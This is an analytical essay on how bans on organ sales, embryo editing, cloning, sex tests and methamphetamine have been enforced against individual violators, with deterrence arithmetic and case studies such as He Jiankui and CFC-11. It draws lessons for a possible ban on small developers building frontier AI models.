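# How bans on profitable practices have been enforced against individuals, and what carries over to small AI developers

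## The bans compared, and why a lone violator differs from a state

Governments have to enforce some bans mainly against individuals. One doctor with a few helpers can transplant a bought kidney, edit the genes of an embryo or tell a pregnant woman the sex of her fetus, and a couple of people with simple equipment can make methamphetamine. Most of these acts bring in money, and some bring fame. The usual offender is a *lone violator*, meaning an individual, clinic, firm or small network that breaks a ban without a state's backing. Authorities have tried to stop lone violators by looking for them, relying on the norms of their professions, restricting supplies, cutting off payment and punishing those they catch. How well each method worked bears on whether governments could stop a small group from building a highly capable AI model if they decided to forbid it.

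### Five bans

Nearly every country forbids the sale of organs for transplant. Iran is the one well-known exception, with a legal and supervised system of kidney sales. Under the U.S. Code's *Prohibition of organ purchases* (2023), anyone who knowingly acquires or transfers a human organ "for valuable consideration" faces up to five years in prison, a fine of up to $50,000, or both. *Ending the organ trade* (Albertsen, 2025) traces the American ban to 1984, when Congress reacted to H. Barry Jacobs, a Virginia physician who had lost his registration and set up an organisation to buy kidneys from living sellers. Britain passed a ban in 1989, after the discovery that three doctors at a private London hospital had transplanted four kidneys bought abroad. One of the sellers, a Turkish printing worker with a sick daughter, got £2,500, according to *A fair exchange*, a paper in favour of compensating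 donors.

Middlemen take most of the money in the organ trade. The Congressional Research Service's *International Organ Trafficking* (2021) cites estimates by the NGO Global Financial Integrity of about 12,000 illegal transplants a year, some 8,000 of them kidneys, in a trade worth $840 million to $1.7 billion, or roughly $70,000 to $142,000 per transplant. Recipients pay between $100,000 and $237,000 for an organ, while a kidney seller gets anything from a few hundred dollars in poor countries to $20,000 or $30,000 in richer ones. These figures are guesses about a hidden market, accurate to an order of magnitude at best, but individual cases look similar. Russian prosecutors said that buyers paid one international network at least €80,000 per operation, as Parlo (2026) reported in *Почки бедных россиян продавали за 80 тысяч евро* ("Kidneys of poor Russians sold for 80,000 euros"). Investigators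 in the same case said that the network had promised its sellers €15,000 to €17,000 and never paid them, according to Ynetnews' *Israeli-Ukrainian man arrested in Moscow, accused of running global organ trafficking ring*. Even if it had paid them, the network would have had more than €60,000 per operation left for surgery, travel and profit.

*Reproductive cloning* means creating a child with the nuclear DNA of one existing person. A scientist replaces the nucleus of an egg with the nucleus of a body cell from that person, then starts a pregnancy with the resulting embryo. Many countries make this a crime, including Britain since 2001. The United States has no federal statute against it and has relied on the position of its Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which considers any human cloning in the country illegal. Nobody can quote a market price, because nobody has shown that a cloned child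 exists. The people who tried to clone a child, or said they did, had mixed motives. The Congressional Research Service's *Human Cloning* (2006) lists fertility doctors who offered the method to infertile couples, and Clonaid, a company founded by the leader of a sect that believes extraterrestrials made life on Earth by genetic engineering.

*Heritable genome editing* means changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm used to start a pregnancy, so that descendants can inherit the change. Many countries forbid it by statute. In the United States, a clause that Congress attaches to the FDA's budget prevents the agency from authorising clinical trials, which has much the same effect without a criminal ban. The scientist who does it first in some new form gains renown. He Jiankui presumably hoped for this when he announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018. A clinic could one day charge parents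 who carry a serious genetic disease or who want a taller or cleverer child, but the size of that market is speculative.

India's ban on prenatal sex tests concerns a far more ordinary service. Many Indian families prefer sons, and some abort a fetus when they learn it is a girl. A 1994 law forbids doctors and clinics to reveal the sex of a fetus and requires clinics to register if they use ultrasound. A first offence carries up to three years in prison. A clinic earns a modest fee per test, but it can do many tests a day with a machine it already owns for lawful reasons.

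Almost every country forbids the unlicensed production of methamphetamine, in line with a 1971 United Nations convention, and American courts can impose life sentences for large quantities. Producers start from a *precursor*, a chemical from which an illegal drug is made. The precursor for methamphetamine has often been ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, both found in cold medicines. A home producer may supply only himself and a few acquaintances, while a large laboratory sells wholesale to distributors. The gain therefore ranges from a personal supply of the drug to a fortune.

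### States and lone violators

A treaty binds governments, and it affects a surgeon only after a government has turned it into law and had the police enforce it. The Council of Europe's convention against organ trafficking, for example, calls on governments to make it a criminal offence to remove an organ without consent, or in exchange for a financial gain to the donor or a third party. When Azerbaijan ratified the convention in May 2026, the Council of Europe (2026) counted 16 parties. If one of them ignores its duties, the others can complain, send inspectors where a treaty provides for them, withhold aid or impose sanctions. There are about 200 states, each with a known territory and a government that expects to deal with its neighbours for decades.

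None of that applies to a clinic. The world has millions of doctors, and the forbidden act often looks just like a permitted one. Illegal transplants frequently take place in hospitals that also perform legal ones. Albertsen points out that the operation itself is legal, even when the patient travels abroad and the donor is a stranger. Only the payment to the donor breaks the law, and it leaves no trace in the patient's body.

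Enforcers cannot rely on victims to report violations of these bans. *Law, Public Enforcement of* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2008) explains that when victims know who harmed them, the state can leave much of the enforcement to their lawsuits, but when they do not know, the state has to investigate. Organ sellers usually know the broker but have good reason to keep quiet, because selling was also a crime. Undocumented migrants risk even more by going to the police, and *Kidney sales by migrants* describes how traffickers single them out. Methamphetamine buyers have no wish to report their sellers. With cloning and embryo editing, the child cannot complain before birth.

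However, a lone violator depends on others for things a state can provide for itself. A government can license its own doctors, build its own laboratory with tax money and refuse to extradite anyone. A private surgeon needs a licence from a medical board, an operating theatre, drugs from a supplier, nurses who keep quiet and patients who can pay, sometimes through an insurer. Any of these people or institutions can refuse to cooperate, and several can report the surgeon. The World Health Organization's guiding principles on transplantation already use this dependence by asking health professionals to stay out of transplants that involve payment to the donor and asking that insurance not cover them.

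States still matter, because a lone violator can look for a country that will not or cannot act. According to Albertsen, most buyers get their organs in countries with little capacity or will to deal with the trade. Pakistan has had a transplant law since 2010 with prison terms of up to ten years, but trafficking networks still exploit gaps in its laboratories and regulatory bodies, according to a report summarised in IANS's *Pakistan's illegal kidney trade thrives despite transplant law* (2026). *Displacement* is when a forbidden practice moves to another place, method or supplier after enforcement, and it is a reason to be careful about claiming that a national ban "worked".

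### When a violation pays

The economist Gary Becker gave the standard account of an offender's choice. In Becker (1974), *Crime and Punishment*, a person commits an offence if it offers more expected utility than the same time and resources would bring in other activities. For someone who is indifferent to risk, this comes down to a comparison of sums of money. Let G be the gain from the violation over the best lawful alternative, p the chance of punishment, and S the full cost of the punishment to the offender, counting prison, lost income and lost reputation as well as fines. With probability 1 − p the offender keeps G, and with probability p he ends up with G − S. The expected result is

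(1 − p) × G + p × (G − S) = G − p × S,

so the violation pays when G > p × S.

A hypothetical surgeon would gain $100,000 from one illegal operation and has a 1% chance of being punished. The penalty deters him only if he considers it worse than losing $10 million, because 1% of $10 million is $100,000. The largest fine in the American organ statute is $50,000, so each of the five years in prison would have to be as bad for him as losing almost $2 million. If he would pay $200,000 to avoid a year in prison, the maximum sentence and fine together are equivalent to losing $1.05 million, and they deter him only if his chance of punishment is above about 9.5%.

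A government can make up for a low p with a very high S only if offenders have enough to lose. Raising the fine is attractive because detectives cost money and a larger fine costs almost nothing. Polinsky and Shavell give the formula: if an act does harm h, the ideal fine is h divided by p. (That fine still lets through acts whose gain exceeds their harm. A ban is meant to stop those acts too, so its minimum fine depends on the gain.) But a surgeon who owns $2 million cannot lose $10 million. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed parties who cannot pay what they owe, and the problem grows as detection gets worse, because a smaller p calls for a larger fine. Polinsky and Shavell would raise fines as far as the offender's wealth allows and only then turn to prison. Prison also has diminishing returns, because the first years may hurt most and people discount years that lie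 far ahead. *Russia sentences Israeli organ smuggler to 12 years*, in The Standard, reports the sentence a Moscow court gave one member of the kidney network. For that sentence to deter as much as a $10 million loss, each year would have to count for more than $800,000 on average.

The evidence supports this. In *Deterrence*, Nagin reviewed the research and concluded that the certainty of being caught deters more than the severity of what follows. Researchers found no apparent deterrent effect when gun offenders in Richmond, Virginia, began to face much longer federal sentences. California's "three strikes" law did better. Arrest rates were about 20% lower among people whose next serious conviction could bring 25 years or more, though the cost of the imprisonment probably far exceeded the benefit. These studies are about street crime, and a transplant surgeon may well think harder about a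 long sentence than a young man with a gun does. But one of Nagin's explanations for why certainty matters more seems to fit professionals especially well: a person can lose friends, work and social standing just from being arrested, and these informal losses may far exceed the legal penalty. S is therefore large for a licensed doctor even under a mild statute, while someone with no licence or reputation risks only the legal penalty.

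Mistakes by courts weaken deterrence further. Suppose courts acquit a share a of guilty defendants and convict a share c of innocent ones, and people who obey the law run the same risk p of ending up in court as those who break it. Breaking the law then adds only p × (1 − a − c) × S to the expected penalty. With a at 20% and c at 5%, the $10 million in the example becomes $13.3 million. Courts could easily acquit guilty people in organ cases, since some of the doctors involved say they knew nothing of any payment.

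Breaking a ban repeatedly raises the chance of getting caught. If each illegal operation carries an independent 1% risk of discovery, a surgeon who performs 50 of them has a 39% chance of being caught at least once, and the police can then close the business. People who trade in kidneys or drugs take this risk repeatedly, while someone who wants to produce one cloned child or one dangerous file takes it once.

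### What each tool changes

An attempt also has a cost, C, whether or not anyone finds out. The condition then becomes G − C > p × S, and each enforcement tool changes one or more of its terms. Investigators and informants raise p. Payment controls lower G, for instance when an insurer refuses to reimburse a transplant abroad. *Supply control*, a restriction on the materials, machines or services that a forbidden practice needs, raises C, and it can also raise p if sellers keep records of who bought what. Punishment raises S, and a prison term also keeps the offender from repeating the act while it lasts. Professional norms can affect three of the terms, since a colleague who declines to help raises C, one who calls the authorities raises p, and a profession that shuns the offender raises S.

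The numbers below are hypothetical and continue the surgeon's example.

| Change | G − C | p | Penalty needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100,000 | 1% | more than $10 million |
| Payment control halves the gain | $50,000 | 1% | more than $5 million |
| Supply control adds $60,000 in costs | $40,000 | 1% | more than $4 million |
| Better detection | $100,000 | 5% | more than $2 million |
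| Payment and supply control together | −$10,000 | 1% | none |

In the last row, the surgeon would lose money even if nobody caught him. Unlike punishment, then, controls on payment and supplies can work when detection fails. But they work only on people who want money and need the controlled supplies. No insurer can reduce G for a sect that wants a clone for religious reasons, or for a scientist who wants to be first. The condition also assumes that offenders roughly know p, and someone who is sure of getting away with it will act as if p were zero.

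### The AI case

A *frontier model* is an AI model about as capable as the best that exist at the time, so what counts as one changes from year to year. Developers train a model by running software that processes huge amounts of data and gradually adjusts billions of numbers, called *model weights*, until the model performs well. Anyone who has the weights and suitable hardware can run the model or train it further, and the weights can be copied like any other file. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used in training, and lawmakers can use it to decide which models a rule covers. An *AI chip* is a processor built for the calculations needed to train and use AI. If a training run takes 10^26 operations and each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 of them per second, a single chip would need about 7,900 years, and 10,000 chips would need a little over nine months.

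A *small developer* is a person or group outside the large AI companies that tries to train or modify a frontier-level model. Training one from scratch takes a very large number of chips, the electricity to run them and skilled people. Modifying an existing model can take a tiny fraction of that, if the developer can get its weights. C may therefore be enormous for training but small for modification, and a ban that stops developers from training a model may do little to stop them from modifying one.

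For AI, this is mostly a question about a possible future ban. Existing laws on frontier models generally require developers to do things such as testing and reporting, but leave the development itself legal. Nobody can look up a detection rate or a typical sentence for the offence, as one can at least try to do for kidney brokers. The gain from breaking a ban is also uncertain, because a group might want such a model for profit, for prestige, for a cause or for use as a weapon.

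## How violators were found

People are punished for breaking a ban only if someone notices the offence and reports it to a person with the power to act, who then acts. The chance of punishment, p, is the product of the chances of each step, so it can be close to zero even when dozens of people know about the offence, as happened with He Jiankui, the Chinese biophysicist behind the first gene-edited babies.

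### He Jiankui's experiment

On 10 June 2017, two couples came to the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen to hear about an experimental fertility treatment. Science's *The untold story of the ‘circle of trust’ behind the world’s first* describes the meeting, based on a video. Both husbands had HIV. He Jiankui offered to use CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, to disable the CCR5 gene in the couples' embryos. HIV needs the protein made from this gene to infect immune cells. Washing the sperm already prevented the father from passing the virus to the child, so the edit could only protect the children from infection later in life.

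Eight couples had enrolled by September, and one later dropped out. *How a Chinese Scientist Broke the Rules to Create the First* (Rana, 2019) explains that China had no statute against the experiment, only a 2003 guideline that prohibited it without setting out penalties. According to Rana, the team also deceived the people best placed to notice. A Shenzhen hospital had supposedly given ethical approval, but its parent company later called the document a forgery. An embryologist at another hospital edited the embryos without telling his employer or the doctor who implanted them. China barred people with HIV from fertility treatment, so when that hospital asked for the father's blood, the team sent a man without the virus in his place. Provincial investigators reported much the same, according to *Making sense of it all* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2021), although they published no evidence.

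The first pregnancy in He Jiankui's trial began in the spring of 2018, and twin girls were born that October. By then another woman in the trial was pregnant or soon would be. He Jiankui wanted to publish in *Nature*, which requires authors to enter clinical trials in a public registry before they submit a paper, so on 8 November he posted a description of the trial in the Chinese registry, with genetic data on the twins (MIT Technology Review, *Why the paper on the CRISPR babies stayed secret for so long*, 2019). Antonio Regalado, a reporter for MIT Technology Review, found the entry and published his story on 25 November. Regalado did not yet know of any birth. The files showed only that the team was recruiting couples and had tested fetuses as late as 24 weeks (The Open Notebook, *Storygram*, 2019).

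Someone at the registry had presumably read the entry before Regalado did, but the registry seems to have handled a forbidden experiment as an incomplete application. Caixin's *Scientist Dodged Questions on Ethics of Gene-Editing Experiment* reports that the registry told He Jiankui on 8 November that his trial did not meet its requirements. It had questions about the ethics review, the consent process and the funding. Caixin mentions no warning to the police or the health ministry in the next 17 days.

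Regalado's discovery also came late. He Jiankui had already given his manuscript to the Associated Press and planned to announce the births himself, probably in January. The story brought the news forward by about two months but did not prevent the twins' birth or the second pregnancy. The discovery was possible only because He Jiankui wanted recognition. A clinic that edited embryos for paying customers would have had no reason to register anything.

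### What his confidants knew and did

Ryan Ferrell, the publicist He Jiankui hired, later listed about 60 people outside the study who had known or suspected what was going on. Science names several of them, including a Nobel laureate, business executives and people who wrote an influential American report on gene editing. Medical Xpress (2019) reports that William Hurlbut, a Stanford physician and ethicist who had talked with He Jiankui, said a year later that many people had known and many had encouraged He.

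As a young researcher, He Jiankui had worked under the Stanford bioengineer Stephen Quake. Quake heard of the plan in 2016 and told The New York Times, for its article *Gene-Edited Babies*, that he had called it a terrible idea. When this made no impression, he advised his former student to get ethical approval and proper consent. In the emails Quake showed the newspaper, mostly from 2017 and 2018, he never told He Jiankui to stop. Quake answered the news of the pregnancy with "Wow, that's quite an achievement!" and forwarded it to a senior gene-editing expert, who replied that he had assumed this had already happened. In October Quake told another prominent scientist about the birth and again met little surprise. Quake defended himself by saying that a hospital committee had approved the work and was responsible for supervising it.

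The Nobel laureate Craig Mello sat on the scientific advisory board of He Jiankui's sequencing company. When he learned of the pregnancy in April 2018, he objected that the edit served no real medical need and put the child at risk, and he asked not to "be kept in the loop". Mello stayed on as an adviser for eight more months, according to the Associated Press article *US Nobelist stayed on as adviser to Chinese scientist He Jiankui’s firm*. A spokeswoman for his university told Rana that Mello had thought the email was about someone else's experiment. That seems inconsistent with his reply, which warned He Jiankui about "the child you are editing".

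Michael Deem of Rice University, He Jiankui's doctoral adviser, may have taken part in the work rather than only known about it. He attended the June 2017 meeting, and the paper sent to Nature listed him as an author. In the Associated Press's *Could anyone have stopped gene-edited babies experiment?* (2018), he defended the work and said he had been present when some participants gave consent. His lawyers later said that he had not conducted the research and had never met anyone whose embryos were edited. According to Williams's *The US Scientists Who Knew About CRISPRed Babies*, a source told the news site STAT that Deem regularly received data on the participants, which he denies. Rice investigated him, and he left the university in 2020.

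Two other Stanford scientists tried to talk He Jiankui out of his plan. William Hurlbut spent many hours with him and came to suspect that he had already implanted an embryo. Hurlbut hoped that a personal relationship would hold him back. Matthew Porteus, a pediatric oncologist, heard early in 2018 that a hospital had approved the plan and spent more than half an hour angrily telling him why it was wrong. The team had already tried to start a pregnancy by then, but Porteus assumed that he had changed He's mind.

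Others saw a business opportunity in it. Steve Lombardi, a consultant, sought investors for a proposed "genetic medical tourism" company, though he told He Jiankui to take the ethics seriously. John Zhang, who runs a fertility clinic in New York, discussed opening a clinic in China with He Jiankui, but says he had nothing to do with the babies. Bill Efcavitch, an adviser to the sequencing company, told Science that he had secretly hoped the pregnancy would fail.

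Nobody is known to have told a Chinese regulator, the police or the university about He Jiankui's experiment before Regalado's story appeared. *How Should Science Respond to CRISPR'd Babies?* (Greely, 2019) lists seven academics who had hints or direct knowledge of it, including Quake, Mello, Deem, Porteus, Hurlbut and Hurlbut's son Benjamin, an ethicist at Arizona State University. Greely writes that none of them disclosed it in advance to anyone, although Quake told two colleagues. Rumours reached organisers of a gene-editing summit in Hong Kong about a month before it began. *Henry T Greely on He Jiankui's CRISPR babies* (Greely, 2021) quotes one of them, Robin Lovell-Badge, recalling that they responded by inviting He to speak. Jennifer Doudna, a co-inventor of CRISPR, got an email about the births on 22 November and alerted fellow organisers within about a day.

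One local official may have known about He Jiankui's work without needing a report. He Jiankui wrote in a text message that he had discussed the timing of his announcement with "Mayor Xie", whom two people close to him identified to Science as a deputy mayor of a Shenzhen district. Xie did not answer the magazine's questions. If the message is accurate, at least one member of the local government knew about the work and did not stop it, so detection was not the only failure.

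*Making sense of it all* points out that the trial closed as soon as the public learned of it. An earlier report, in April 2018, might well have prevented the second pregnancy, though it would have come too late to prevent the twins' conception.

### Why sixty confidants were worth so little

Suppose that n people know about a violation and each independently reports it with probability q. All of them stay silent with probability (1 − q)^n, so the chance of at least one report is 1 − (1 − q)^n. Among 60 people, that chance is 45% if q is 1% and 95% if q is 5%. Complete silence would have had less than a 5% chance of happening if q had been 5% or more, so q was probably below about 5% in this case.

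The estimate depends heavily on Ferrell's count, which includes people who only suspected something and others who learned of it late. If 20 people knew enough to make a credible report, the same calculation shows only that q is below 14%. For the seven academics on Greely's list, the upper limit is 35%, which is too high to be informative.

The assumption of independence is also wrong, because He Jiankui did not choose his confidants at random. According to MIT Technology Review, he kept detailed records of who supported his plans. Rudolf Jaenisch, a biologist at MIT, told him early on that the idea was nuts and never heard about it again. A violator who tests people's reactions keeps confiding in the sympathetic ones and stops telling the others before they know anything worth reporting.

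The people who remained had many of the same reasons to keep quiet. Several had heard of the ethics approval, which reassured them. Scientists expect one another to keep unpublished work confidential, and Greely says an informer also risks lawsuits and the hostility of colleagues. None of the Americans had an obvious place to report a scientist in China. Porteus considered telling someone but did not know whom to tell. Quake was worried enough to consult two experts, but both were calm, which probably made it easier for him to stay silent.

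A made-up example shows how much shared reasons for silence matter. Suppose there is a 90% chance that everyone in a circle of 60 people has a reason for silence so strong that none of them would ever report. Otherwise, each member has a 50% chance of reporting. Each person's chance of reporting is still 5%, but the chance that at least one of them reports is about 10%, instead of the 95% it would be if they decided independently. Telling another 60 people of the same kind would hardly increase the violator's risk. One change that affects everybody, such as a well-known office that accepts reports from abroad, could therefore raise that risk more than additional witnesses would.

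### Detection by measurement

Some violations leave a physical trace that an outsider can measure without anyone's cooperation. CFC-11 is a gas that factories once used to make insulating foam. It destroys ozone in the upper atmosphere, and governments agreed under the Montreal Protocol to end its production by 2010. Chemical reactions remove about 2% of the gas in the atmosphere each year, so scientists can measure how fast the total amount declines and calculate how much is still being released.

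Montzka and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found that the atmospheric concentration of CFC-11 fell about half as fast after 2012 as before. They calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%, although countries had reported almost no production since 2006. Old foam leaks some CFC-11, but not enough to explain the increase. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown, which suggested a northern source. In Hawaii, air with more CFC-11 also contained other pollutants typical of eastern Asia.

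*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby et al., 2019) looked for the source using frequent measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, where concentrations jumped when the wind brought polluted air. The researchers used weather models to trace where that air had been, then looked for the pattern of emissions that best explained the jumps. They concluded that eastern China released about 7,000 tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mostly from around Shandong and Hebei provinces. That accounted for 40% to 60% of the global rise. The rest may have come from places too far from any suitable station.

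Air samples could trace emissions to provinces but not to particular factories. Investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, approached Chinese foam companies in 2018, and 18 of them, in ten provinces, confirmed that they used the banned gas. The Chinese authorities then inspected the industry and closed some illegal plants. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, and emissions from eastern China returned to their pre-2013 level. The timing suggests that the publicity and inspections worked, though nobody can separate their effects. The process took more than five years from the first rise in emissions, and it depended on illegal production running to thousands of tonnes.

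In sport, researchers can estimate how many violators drug tests miss by comparing the results with what athletes admit anonymously. *Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys* (Ulrich et al., 2018) reports a survey of 2,167 athletes at the 2011 world championships in Daegu and the Pan-Arab Games in Doha. Each athlete thought of someone's birthday. If it fell in the first ten days of a month, the athlete answered whether the birthday was in the first half of the year. Otherwise, the athlete answered whether they had knowingly doped in the past 12 months. The researchers saw only a yes or a no and could not tell which question it answered.

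About a third of the athletes should have received the birthday question, and half of those should have said yes. If d is the share who doped, the expected share of yes answers is therefore

(2/3) × d + (1/3) × (1/2).

In Daegu, 46% of the answers were yes, which gives an estimated doping rate of about 44%. The estimate for Doha was 57%. Drug tests at the same events were positive in 0.5% of cases in Daegu and 3.6% in Doha.

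Critics doubt that so many athletes doped. Some athletes may have hurried through the survey or misunderstood the instructions, and random answers push the estimate towards 50%. But this could account for only part of the gap. For a true rate of 20% to look like 44%, almost four in five athletes would have had to answer at random. A more serious challenge came from *Hidden figures* (Petróczi and colleagues, 2022), which analysed a different anonymous survey from the same two events. Athletes in that survey saw four harmless statements and one about doping, and reported only how many were true. The estimates were 21% for Daegu and 11% for Doha. The two methods' estimates therefore differ by a factor of two for Daegu and five for Doha, and they rank the two events in opposite order.

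The lower figure for Daegu is still about 40 times the rate of positive tests. The comparison is not exact, since the surveys covered a year and a test looks for substances in the body on one day. Athletes also face tests between competitions, but they know roughly how long each drug remains detectable and can stop in time. Changes in blood values are harder to hide. *Prevalence Estimate of Blood Doping in Elite Track and Field Athletes During Two Major International Events* (Faiss et al., 2020) looked for abnormal patterns in samples from Daegu and estimated that 18% of athletes there had manipulated their blood. That is much closer to the survey figures than to the rate of positive tests, but a pattern that is abnormal enough to use in an estimate may not be strong enough evidence to convict a particular athlete.

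### The trace a bought kidney leaves

A transplanted kidney is easier to detect than a drug. The recipient has to take anti-rejection medicines for as long as the organ works, and doctors have to adjust the dose and check for infection. Someone who buys a kidney abroad therefore soon needs a clinic at home. This is often the clinic that treated them before the trip, where staff can see that a patient who was waiting for a kidney now has one.

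If about 8,000 people a year buy a kidney, as the earlier estimate suggests, and each kidney lasts ten years and requires four check-ups a year, doctors see buyers about 320,000 times a year. The true number could be very different, but buyers clearly bring evidence of the trade into ordinary hospitals all the time.

Little of what doctors learn about kidney purchases reaches the police. Doctors owe their patients confidentiality, and in many countries the exceptions do not clearly cover a crime that is already over. Doctors also rarely have proof of payment, and the patient can say that the kidney came from a cousin. If the purchase took place abroad, the police at home may have no jurisdiction. Doctors also worry that a patient who expects to be reported may stay away and lose the kidney, or die of an infection that a clinic would have caught.

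Some governments have tried to collect the information anyway. A 2015 change to Taiwan's transplant law requires patients who get an organ abroad to tell the hospital that treats them afterward where the operation took place and who performed it, and the hospital passes this on to the authorities. Such a rule is more useful against brokers and surgeons than against patients, because several patients who name the same foreign hospital can reveal a network even if none of them admits to paying. But the rule relies on what patients report, and they have a strong reason to lie.

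### What each channel needs

Of these channels, only measurement works when everyone involved wants secrecy. The violation must release a by-product that the violator can't contain, in amounts large enough to stand out from lawful sources, and there must be instruments in the right place to detect it. A foam industry releases enough gas for this, but a single embryo edit produces nothing that anyone outside the clinic could detect. Even a DNA test of the child would require someone to suspect the parents first.

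Finding violators through public records takes less equipment but depends more on their cooperation. He Jiankui created his own record because he wanted a famous journal to publish his work. Violators who want money can avoid registries, but they may have to advertise, which also creates a record. Someone also has to read the record with the ban in mind, as Regalado did.

Patients know a great deal but have little reason to report it, because they usually wanted the forbidden service. The couples in Shenzhen wanted help conceiving that other clinics would have refused them, and three of the volunteers later wrote to the judiciary that they had known the risks. Organ buyers depend on the doctors they would have to report. Sellers have less to protect, and one of them exposed the Medicus clinic in Kosovo after he fell ill at Pristina airport in 2008. Investigators can also use decoys, as Indian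 authorities did when they sent pregnant women into clinics.

An insider can reveal a violation before it does any harm, which the other channels seldom do. But the insider has to know enough, object strongly enough to accept the personal consequences, and find someone able to act. Vitaly Stepanov, an employee of Russia's anti-doping agency, met the first two conditions and began writing to the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) in 2010 about systematic doping in his country. WADA had no power to investigate at the time, and little happened until he and his wife Yuliya, a runner who had doped, told their story on German television in December 2014. Eleven months later the international athletics federation suspended Russia.

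## What professional norms prevented

Doctors and scientists can restrain a colleague without calling the police. A funder can refuse to pay for an experiment, a university can take away a post, and a journal can reject a paper. Medical boards can withdraw a licence, and conference organisers can leave someone off the programme. Colleagues can also think less of a person, which matters a great deal to most scientists.

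Only some of these measures work before a violation. An ethics committee can refuse permission, and a funder can pay only for work that a committee has approved. A patent owner can restrict how others use the invention. The Broad Institute licenses several CRISPR methods, and its written licences forbid any use for human germline modification, according to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026). However, nonprofit institutions need no written licence for internal research. Journals, employers and medical boards usually act only after a violation. They can still deter people who expect them to act, especially those who want scientific credit, who will almost certainly be found out because they have to reveal what they did to get it.

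### Martin Cline's patients

In May 1979 Martin Cline, who headed the hematology and oncology division at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), asked a university committee for permission to try gene therapy on patients with inherited blood diseases. *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper Cook-Deegan wrote for the American commission that considered human cloning in 1997, reports that Cline resisted outside review because he wanted to keep his ideas from competitors. The committee let him exclude direct rivals, and all four experts it then consulted thought the experiment premature. In July 1980, before the committee had decided, Cline treated a 21-year-old woman in Israel and a 16-year-old girl in Italy. UCLA rejected his proposal the day after he finished.

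Cline had promised the Israeli hospital not to use recombinant DNA, made by joining pieces of DNA from different sources. American guidelines restricted its use. He used it anyway because he thought it more likely to work, and told neither patient. The Departmental Appeals Board's *UCLA School of Medicine, DAB No. 340* (1982) shows how well he knew the prevailing view. About two weeks before the first treatment, he had applied to the National Institutes of Health (NIH) for money to study gene transfer in mice, writing that human therapies "must await the results" of those experiments.

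Rumours soon reached W. French Anderson, an NIH scientist who also wanted to develop gene therapy. He told an NIH ethicist, who telephoned Cline, and Cline denied them. On 8 September the head of the NIH office that oversaw human experiments wrote to UCLA to ask what had happened, and the Los Angeles Times published the story in October. An official with power over Cline's grants was asking questions within two months of the treatments. Nobody did this in He Jiankui's case. Anderson worked for the agency that funded much of Cline's research and had an office for such complaints, while He's American confidants had no obvious place to report what they knew.

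UCLA asked Cline to step down as division chief, at first only while it investigated, according to The Harvard Crimson's *UCLA to Investigate Geneticist* (1980). NIH withheld $162,283 for the mouse project and attached conditions to his other grants. For three years he also had to enclose the NIH report on his conduct with new applications. Cline appealed, arguing that UCLA's committee had been slow, lacked expertise and failed to keep proposals confidential. The Departmental Appeals Board ruled that a faulty review process could not justify ignoring the rules. He remained a professor. Cook-Deegan thinks the main penalty was the damage to his reputation, which was fitting if he had acted for fame.

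The committee in Los Angeles prevented the experiment there, but Cline moved it abroad. The norm's longer-term effect was probably better. An NIH committee began to review gene therapy proposals nationally and had considered 149 by the end of 1996. Researchers have less reason to take a bad proposal to another country if they can get a respected committee to approve a good one.

Cook-Deegan concludes that research moratoria work well in general but that isolated individuals may break them. He counts only two known breaches of the recombinant DNA guidelines, Cline's and an inadvertent one in San Francisco in 1977. The true number may be higher. In the San Francisco case, researchers racing to clone the insulin gene used a carrier molecule that NIH had not yet certified. A reporter exposed the breach before their laboratory heads formally reported it. A federal judge later found that the researchers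 had continued after learning of the mistake.

Funders also have little control over people who don't need their money. When the United States stopped funding research on in vitro fertilisation (IVF), private clinics carried on with it. Congress's technology office observed in 1988 that the government had thereby lost its most direct means of preventing unacceptable practices.

### Did He Jiankui think he complied?

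In January 2015 Jennifer Doudna and other scientists met in California's Napa Valley to discuss CRISPR. In March, 18 people published a recommendation in *Science* to "strongly discourage" any attempt at clinical use of germline editing in humans while society discussed it. Henry Greely, who signed it, wrote in Stanford Law School's *Of Science, CRISPR-Cas9, and Asilomar* that he thought it clearly covered making babies, though he admitted that the text left open whether it covered laboratory experiments on embryos. Some people also proposed a moratorium on those experiments, but *Genome Editing in Medicine* recounts that the proposal had little effect and several groups went on to publish embryo studies.

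The US national academies had opposed clinical trials of heritable genome editing, but in 2017 one of their committees concluded that trials might be permitted in future, under strict conditions. *Heritable Genome Editing in a Global Context* notes that such recommendations concerned only the prevention of severe genetic disorders. The American Society of Human Genetics was more cautious that year. It called starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo inappropriate, though it saw no reason to forbid laboratory work.

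It is hard to accept the defence that this wording was vague enough for He Jiankui to believe that he met the conditions. The twins had no genetic disorder to prevent, and China's guideline forbade the experiment. If he thought he was complying, he also had no reason to send someone else's blood to the hospital. According to *Points to consider in the development of national human genome editing policy*, Chinese state media reported that He and two associates had knowingly violated regulations. That report would be weak evidence by itself, but it is consistent with the other evidence.

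He may instead have thought that other scientists would forgive him. Suppose that a scientist who breaks a norm gains G if his profession comes to admire the result, and loses S if it does not. If the chance of admiration is f, his expected result is

f × G − (1 − f) × S,

so the violation pays when f > S / (G + S). If disgrace would be three times as bad for him as fame would be good, he needs to believe that f is above 75%.

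He had some reason to be optimistic. Several confidants had encouraged him, and doctors had once condemned IVF too. Howard Bauchner, then editor of the medical journal JAMA, told MIT Technology Review that people often see early breakthroughs as unethical and later change their minds. When the news broke, one Chinese state outlet praised the work as a national success, then deleted the item. Vague statements probably mattered because they made eventual approval look likely, even to someone who knew he was breaking the current rules.

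The organisers of the November 2018 summit in Hong Kong, where He Jiankui presented his work, risked giving the same impression. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* reports that they called trials too risky "at this time" but added that it was time to define a "translational pathway" towards them.

### The paper that journals turned down

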